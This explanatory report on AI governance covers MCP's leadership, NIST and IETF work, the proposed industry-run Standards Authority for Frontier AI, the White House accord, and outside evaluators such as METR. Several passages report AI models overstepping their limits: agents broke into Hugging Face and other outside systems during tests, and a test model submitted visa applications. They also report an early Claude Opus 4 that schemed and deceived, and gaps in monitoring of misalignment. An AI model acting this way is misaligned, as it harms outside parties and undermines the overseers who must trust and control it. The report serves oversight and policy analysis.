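The maintainers argue that a fast-growing project needs few decision-makers. The Model Context Protocol proposal on contributor roles limits the core group to keep a "coherent technical vision while the project scales". The history of internet protocols partly supports this, since OSI's large committees produced specifications that engineers struggled to use. The need for speed justifies a small group, but it does not justify leaders whom nobody can remove. PyTorch has a single leader who can be dismissed. Python, which the Model Context Protocol governance proposal names as an inspiration, gave up its leader for life in 2018 and now has an elected steering council. If the maintainers meant the current structure to be temporary, they could set a date for reviewing it, but only the foundation's startup period has an end date.

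Another defence is that nobody has to stay, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and code and develop them separately (known as forking). But a copy starts without the assistants and servers that make MCP valuable, and the companies best placed to support a competitor already back MCP through the foundation. The freedom to leave also protects some participants much more than others. If OpenAI or Google threatened to move its assistant to another protocol, the lead maintainers would have to take notice, because many tool makers would probably follow. A small company or charity that made the same threat would only cut itself off. Bucknall and colleagues add that the argument considers only the people who work on MCP, but if MCP is "critical infrastructure for AI", as its supporters say, other people also have an interest in how it is run.

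The security defence is stronger, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that it may be right. A small group can impose an unpopular improvement that a larger one would argue over for years. MCP's first system for controlling access to restricted servers, introduced in March 2025, relied on a registration method that many developers lacked the expertise to implement. By November, the specification had moved to a different method. Web encryption, by contrast, took nearly two decades to become normal practice after the standard was published.

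But the maintainers kept the old method when they changed the specification, so that existing software would continue to work. A 2026 study, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found a flaw related to that method in 96.6 per cent of the servers it tested. The leads can change the text quickly, but they cannot make everyone else update their software. On the web, browser warnings helped to do that. The companies that make the main AI assistants could similarly warn users about unverified servers or refuse to connect to them. They have this power because they control popular products, so they would keep it even if MCP's contributors elected the lead maintainers.

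### NIST, the IETF and other standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen to support protocols like MCP instead of competing with them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, sets out three aims: helping industry develop standards for agents, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The announcement does not name MCP or propose an alternative. Bucknall and colleagues see the initiative as a sign of growing official acceptance that a standard can come from outside the traditional standards bodies.

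Most of NIST's published work under the initiative has been consultation and guidance. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity by 2 April, and planned meetings on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* describes a related project for health care, finance and education. NIST staff then began a series of articles on how to establish which agent is acting and what it may do, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. This work could influence MCP, whose access rules address a similar problem, but MCP's maintainers do not have to follow it.

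NIST is also unlikely to act as a check on the companies behind MCP. Its announcement includes the goal of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and all eight platinum members are American. Other governments may not share that goal. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and a Chinese government research academy have both begun to write standards for AI agents.

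The IETF's clearest link to MCP is that MCP uses standards the IETF wrote for other purposes. MCP's access rules build on OAuth, an IETF standard for giving one piece of software limited access to an account held with another, and Delimarsky added another IETF specification to them. MCP's use of these standards does not mean that the IETF has reviewed or approved MCP.

The difference is easy to miss with newer agent protocols. W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) sets up a group under the web's main standards body to build on an agent protocol in the IETF's Independent Submission Stream. Documents in that stream do not go through the IETF's consensus process, so they do not have its endorsement. The group's reports will not be official W3C standards either. Developers could easily but wrongly assume that both organizations had approved the protocol.

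## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: developers regulating themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already help run the Model Context Protocol through the Agentic AI Foundation. They now plan another joint body with the more sensitive job of writing safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly themselves. The body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. The best-known American example, the brokerage regulator FINRA, answers to a federal agency, but the companies reportedly intend the Authority to have no government supervisor.

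### From the Frontier Model Forum to the Authority

The industry's first, modest attempt at regulating itself came in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists the conditions for joining: a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to joint projects. The Forum defined "frontier model" itself, so the founders could decide which competitors belonged. This did little harm, because they gave the Forum no power to punish anyone. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

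On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger, a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the plan, industry would pay for the body and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling in the market.

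The heads of the other two companies had published their own plans in the previous few weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed mostly about how much power to give the federal government.

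Washington then declined to take the power. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both could be true, since executives this powerful can change minds inside an administration. According to 李, officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

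The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed sources who said the three companies had discussed the idea before Amodei publicly called, in September, for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

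Only Hassabis's proposal and OpenAI's confirmation are on the record. The Authority's name, timetable and functions, and the candidates to run it, come from The Information's unnamed sources. By 6 December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch, a charter or a chief executive. The companies still had time to meet their target, but the White House may have pre-empted them by signing an auditing accord with six companies five days after The Information's report.

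### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third job may be the hardest. If a company has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, a usable standard would have to specify which capabilities, how hard testers must try to bring them out, what the company must do if they succeed, and when the duty begins. In one of the incidents that made the subject urgent, OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes another, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Both happened during testing,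 so a check just before release could have come too late to prevent them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) makes the more general point that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system.

The working group hasn't settled whether the Authority should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want to supplement its tests. This could add useful scrutiny, but it could also lead each body to assume that the other has checked a model.

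Membership is also unsettled. Under the reported plan, the first round of evaluations would leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models. They could come under the rules later if their models crossed a capability threshold set by the Authority. Starting without them is awkward on safety grounds, because an open-weight developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. It is easier to defend on practical grounds, since the Authority can't compel a company that hasn't joined.

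金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others considered for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific advisers, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Some of these people had not yet heard from the companies, so the list is better evidence that the founders want a body with friends in both parties than of who will run it. Christiano's OpenAI role also shows how few people have the relevant expertise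 and no tie to a developer.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), authority over nearly everything FINRA does.

1. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public must register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA.
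2. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and approves or rejects it. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
3. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring complaints before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm.
4. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

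Public governors, who must have no significant ties to the industry, outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Three of those seats are for small firms, one is for mid-sized firms and three are for large firms, so the biggest companies can't fill all seven. The SEC can remove FINRA's officers or withdraw its registration.

A scandal explains some of this. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers' regulator, FINRA's predecessor the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to enforce its rules against them and had given them too much influence over its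 disciplinary process. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing boards.

The dealers captured the association even though it had compulsory membership and a federal supervisor. The Authority would start without either (see the comparison below).

| Feature | FINRA | The Authority, as reported |
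|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No government body |
| Inspection | FINRA's own staff | Outside testers and qualified auditors, perhaps its own tests too |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Undecided |
| Appeals | FINRA council, SEC, federal courts | No published procedure |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Undecided |
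| Removal of leaders | SEC can remove officers | No published procedure |

The first row matters most. An expelled brokerage has to stop trading with the public, whereas a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. Membership might become practically compulsory anyway if large customers, insurers or cloud companies insisted on it. Browser makers gained their power over certificate authorities in roughly this way, by controlling something that those authorities needed. But the Authority would control nothing of this kind when it opened. It would depend on its three founders continuing to obey its rules, even though they could leave at any time, and they would be most tempted to leave when a rule delayed an important product.

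### The court challenge to FINRA

The Authority's founders also chose a model, FINRA, whose powers are being challenged in court. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, of misusing customers' money and charging excessive fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account. A hearing panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of defying an order to stop and started a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution bars a private corporation from exercising this kind of government power.

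In November 2024, two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA may not expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. They reasoned that an expelled firm would probably be out of business by the time a review arrived. They let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue, though the third judge would have stopped that too. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. That left the ruling in place and Alpine's broader claims, including one about how FINRA appoints its officers, still to be argued in the lower courts.

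The ruling concerned a request for a temporary order, so it did not settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. But it does suggest a limit for any AI body that Congress might base on FINRA. If federal law required developers to get the body's approval before releasing a model, a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars, and the company would have a good argument that a government agency must be able to review the refusal before it took effect. Hassabis's version, with federal oversight, could provide for that review. The present version largely avoids the constitutional problem because membership is voluntary and the body isn't exercising government power, but this also means it lacks the compulsion that makes FINRA effective.

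### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord's title uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both build models and run very large cloud businesses.

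Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page text deliberately light-touch. The text commits each company to "four layers of controls and auditing" but set no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on some dates in early December.

| Layer | What the company does | Deadline |
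|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announces a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Has minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Forms a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | Hires an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

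The layers are sensible, and large companies already manage their accounts in much the same way. An internal team may notice a problem that engineers missed, and an outside auditor can tell the board about one that managers would rather not mention. But every layer is part of the company or works for it. No deadline applies to the auditors' findings, and the pledges carry no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke a public promise might in principle face a case for deceiving consumers, though no official has threatened one. The Federal Trade Commission brings such cases, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its chairman helps to lead the government's task force on AI.

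Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly helped stop the draft order, signed the accord. This suggests they did not expect it to constrain them much. Amodei also signed but called it only "a start".

The accord's one reference to stronger measures is vague. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord suggests it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Press accounts mention no role for a self-regulatory organisation, but the accord leaves room for one because it requires auditors without specifying who is qualified or what they should check. Deciding both is among the jobs the Authority wants. However, the six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, probably before the Authority exists, so each will choose its own without a common standard.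 If the Authority later sets qualifications, its founders will have an interest in ones that their existing auditors meet.

A second title has caused some confusion. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" released by the White House and leading AI companies. He describes it as a voluntary document that sets out a path to self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions open. The parties, timing and content all match the accord, so this is probably the same text, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed this, and it could be a companion document.

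The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system through which developers will warn the government of hacks, breaches and similar incidents. This system overlaps with the Authority's planned rules on incident reporting, so a developer could have to report one event to two bodies that define an incident differently.

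### Paying one's own examiner

The simplest objection is that companies would have a conflict of interest, since they would be writing rules that cost them money to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that developers have deep expertise and should inform the rules. But ARI argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them", and points out that developers had weakened some of their safety commitments over the past year. Stan lists Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among other recent critics of self-regulation.

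The sums involved make the concern hard to dismiss. Basu reports that in a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to the New York Times, it emerged on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman had said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. This is some evidence against the concern, though such a delay is easy to reverse.

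Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P are the usual cautionary example. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the issuer normally pays for the grade. An issuer who dislikes one agency's grade can try another agency, so a strict agency risks losing business. Before the crash of 2008, the agencies gave their highest grades to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 later lost it.

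The accord's auditors are much like rating agencies, since each company picks and pays its own auditor. The pressure on them may be even greater, because a rating agency has thousands of clients and only six companies have signed the accord. An auditor paid equally by all six would lose a sixth of its income from signatories if it offended one, and an auditor with a single client would lose all of it.

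The comparison with credit rating agencies fits the Authority less well. Common tests and qualifications would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an easy auditor, which is an advantage over the accord alone. But developers would also control the criteria, whereas bond issuers did not write the agencies' rating methods. An honest, thorough auditor could therefore still approve a dangerous model because the standard didn't require the right test.

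Finance also offers a possible remedy that was never tried. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency for each new complex security. Congress reduced the plan to a study, and the SEC did not adopt it. The Authority could collect audit fees in a common fund and assign auditors by lottery, much as the IETF does to choose the people who select its leaders. Developers would still pay, but auditors could not win more work by being lenient. Nothing in the reported plan suggests that the founders have considered this.

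### Smaller rivals, competition law and other governments

Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will shut out competitors, especially open-weight developers. The plan would initially exempt many of them, but an exempt company has no obvious way to influence the standards, and could find them already settled when its models reach the threshold. The costs also fall unevenly. A hypothetical $5 million test programme would be trivial for Google but might take a tenth of a start-up's budget. If hospitals or banks began to demand the Authority's certificate, a small developer without one might lose those customers even if its models were safe.

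Standards bodies have excluded rivals in this way before. In 1980 the US fire protection association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model building code. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel pipe, and its allies signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube from competition law. The IETF's rules are meant to prevent a similar influx of new volunteers.

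Competition law could therefore restrain the Authority, but it could also make honest cooperation risky. American courts generally allow competitors to agree on a safety standard if the process is fair and the standard has a real purpose. An agreement among the three leading companies to slow their releases, roughly what Amodei wants for the industry, would be harder to defend because it could leave customers with fewer products at higher prices.

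Government supervision would help protect the body from lawsuits. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could not rely on its role as a self-regulator for protection after it made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Court ruled this way partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. FINRA has more room to act because the SEC reviews its actions. Dropping federal oversight let the three companies set up their body more quickly, but it also left the body more exposed to lawsuits. That exposure would grow the more firmly the body acted against a competitor. A founder might also use the legal risk as an excuse for keeping the rules weak.

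Other governments have less reason than Washington to trust the plan. All three founding companies are American. Hassabis wanted a US-led body, and Altman's proposal, as Axios describes it, would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply. A European or Indian minister might reasonably ask why three foreign companies, under no public supervision even at home, should decide which models are safe enough for people elsewhere. Two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight. Britain has been friendlier. Its AI Security Institute has offered to contribute expertise to an industry-wide standards effort and does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

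### The case for starting with the developers

The best argument for the Authority is that the people who can tell a meaningful test of a frontier model from an empty one mostly work for the companies that build these models. A government that ignored them would write bad rules. This justifies consulting developers, which ARI also supports, but not giving them the final vote. FINRA, for example, relies on brokers' knowledge but leaves approval of its rules to the SEC.

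Speed is a more serious advantage. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, and a leading developer may release several models in that time. But some FINRA rules take effect at once, and the SEC can suspend them afterwards. An AI body could partly avoid the delay by issuing urgent rules that are reviewed later.

Supporters can also point out that there is no comprehensive federal legislation. The draft order stalled, Congress moved slowly before the November elections and the task force has discussed no new rules. But it would be an overstatement to say that nobody else is regulating developers. ARI (2026), in its blueprint for federal legislation, notes that three states had already passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they manage severe risks. The three founders had each published a plan for a federal law.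 ARI also reports that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. So the US government was already exercising a great deal of power over developers without published standards. The Authority's standards would at least let a company know in advance what it had to do, but a published federal rule would give the same certainty and could bind every developer.

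Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a different case against waiting for Washington. He wants independent standard-setting and auditing that build on companies' existing safety systems, rather than a regulator under White House control. The worry about political control is reasonable, because a president who could hold back one company's model could favour its rivals or demand something in return. But his argument supports a body independent of both the companies and the president, and the Authority would be independent only of the president.

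According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation without solving the problem. The Forum's history gives this some support. It had promoted common standards for three years before three of its four founders, which by then had the world's most capable models, decided that they needed another body to write the standards. The Authority would still go further than the Forum if it published its tests and named the companies that failed them. If it did neither, it would be hard to distinguish from the Forum.

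### Dividing the work into three

In July 2026, the month of Hassabis's proposal, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggested separating three functions that the Authority might combine: writing specifications, which define what a safe model must do; running the test infrastructure, meaning the secure computers, data and software that testers need; and evaluation, which means applying the tests to a model and judging the result. Under their proposal, industry would not fund the writing of specifications.

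If a specification allows a model to give would-be attackers only "limited" help in making a biological weapon, whoever defines "limited" largely decides, before any test takes place, which models will pass. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing if a developer that funds the testing laboratory makes testing slow or inconvenient. But a slightly too lenient definition can go unnoticed for years, and every later evaluation will repeat the error. It therefore makes sense to be strict about industry funding for specifications. Such funding is easier to accept for test infrastructure, which is expensive and which several evaluators can share.

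The plan would still leave developers with influence, because specification writers would depend on them for information about how the models work. The IETF has a similar problem, since large equipment makers employ many of its most influential authors, even though nobody can buy a vote. Open drafts and public comments would help, as would a rule barring specification writers from taking a job with a developer for a year or two afterwards. Evaluation would need separate protection, because evaluators paid by developers face the same pressure as rating agencies, however good the specification is.

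Somebody also has to pay for writing the specifications, and the obvious candidates are governments and charitable foundations. The work would cost very little compared with what developers spend on computing. But public money has to pass through the same political system that produced the stalled order, and many foundations that care about AI safety have donors with ties to the leading companies. A fixed public grant over several years would be safer than foundation money, because a minister or president could not easily withdraw it after an unwelcome decision.

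## METR and the government testing institutes: evaluators as a check on developers

The White House accord commits six AI companies to hire outside auditors. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already let outsiders examine their models or safety claims, which provides some evidence of what outside checks can achieve. The best-known evaluators are METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California; Apollo Research, a London organisation that specialises in testing models for deception; and the testing institutes of the US and UK governments. They have exposed weak arguments and dangerous behaviour, and developers have sometimes changed course as a result. But they mostly see what developers choose to show them, and none of them can itself order a company to hold back a model.

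### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Evaluators do two jobs. One is testing models, which means setting them tasks and measuring what they can do or how they behave. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic when it concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

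Testers usually run a model through the developer's online interface. That is enough to show that the model can do something, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model's safeguards may have made it refuse or the tester may have given it poor supporting software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a talk in which Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that better supporting software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Reproducing a test may even require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy.

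In a review, the evaluator reads the developer's case that a model is safe and judges whether the evidence supports it. The case covers matters that no test of the model can settle, such as how staff use it inside the company and who would notice if it misbehaved. A reviewer therefore needs access to the developer's documents and staff more than computing power. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

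A tester who doubts a result can run the test again, while a reviewer usually has to trust the developer's figures. Both need the developer's permission to do their work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

### METR's review of October 2026

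In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page account of the catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Its previous rating was "very low", as a security blog noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument has eight claims, most of which fit into four steps.

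1. The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its own tests.
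4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably stop it, though Anthropic was less sure of this where it had missed the misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument. They called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

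METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted much of the argument, so somebody who read only the two ratings would wrongly think that an independent expert had confirmed Anthropic's case. The two could also disagree about later models, because METR's reason for reassurance weakens with each more capable model, while Anthropic's could in principle hold for several releases. METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, a month before the review appeared.

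The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But members of the public who had studied all 186 pages of the public report would still have been too reassured, and they could learn this only because METR had seen the internal one. They also have to take METR's word for it, because the examples remain private.

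### What the review could make Anthropic do

The review did not oblige Anthropic to strengthen its monitoring, delay a model or even reply. The thresholds at which Anthropic promises extra precautions come from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the August report lists changes to two of them. In November METR reviewed another part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not require Anthropic to act on this finding, because Anthropic sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

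METR still has some influence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR staff then wrote an updated review based on changes that Anthropic was expected to make, and METR (2026) promised another if the published changes affected its opinion. METR's public criticism gave Anthropic a reason to improve the text.

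Preparing for an outsider can also turn up things a company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The discovery and the wider search happened because Anthropic had agreed to give METR the material, and METR did not have to order either.

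Apollo has had the same kind of influence. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice when it released the finished model. That is about as good a response as an evaluator can hope for, but Anthropic was free to ignore the advice or not publish it.

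These evaluators test AI models but have roughly the power of expert advisers, because few regulators or large customers have so far required their approval.

### Funding, personal ties and former employers

METR's policy has been to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations. Developers do give it free model access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These gifts save METR a significant amount of money because it runs models for thousands of hours, and a developer could stop them. METR depends on them less than it once did. In late 2025, it was appealing for donations and estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR 2025). In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

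Critics therefore have a stronger case when they point to personal ties. After Anthropic promised to bring evaluators into its offices, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

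People also move between the organisations. Beth Barnes, one of the possible advisers to the Standards Authority, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI, started the research centre that METR grew out of, and became head of AI safety at the US government's institute in 2024. That institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the next year. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining.

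None of this proves leniency, and the October review does not seem lenient. But accountants have rules about relationships because outsiders cannot tell whether an auditor is biased, and they cannot tell with AI evaluators either. An equally strict rule for evaluators would disqualify many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, since they learned to do so at the companies that build them. A more workable rule might require staff to declare such ties and stay out of reviews of recent employers.

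Apollo, which began in 2023 with grants from charitable funders, raises a different problem because it does research with the companies whose models it tests. In September 2025 it published a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and OpenAI gave it access that few outsiders get. The work was useful, but if Apollo later tests a model trained with that method, it will partly be judging its own idea.

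Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the developer. It names METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's, because Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. As IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes, the companies are choosing their own outside evaluators, so nobody else has to agree that the choice is sound.

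### The right to publish

Evaluators normally work under secrecy agreements. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and in the most restricted cases only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Secrecy protects trade secrets but can also limit what the public learns. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

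Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in its offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk staff do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into them, according to EconoTimes.

The importance of redaction became clear in November, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for a company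 that thinks the industry is already moving too quickly, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

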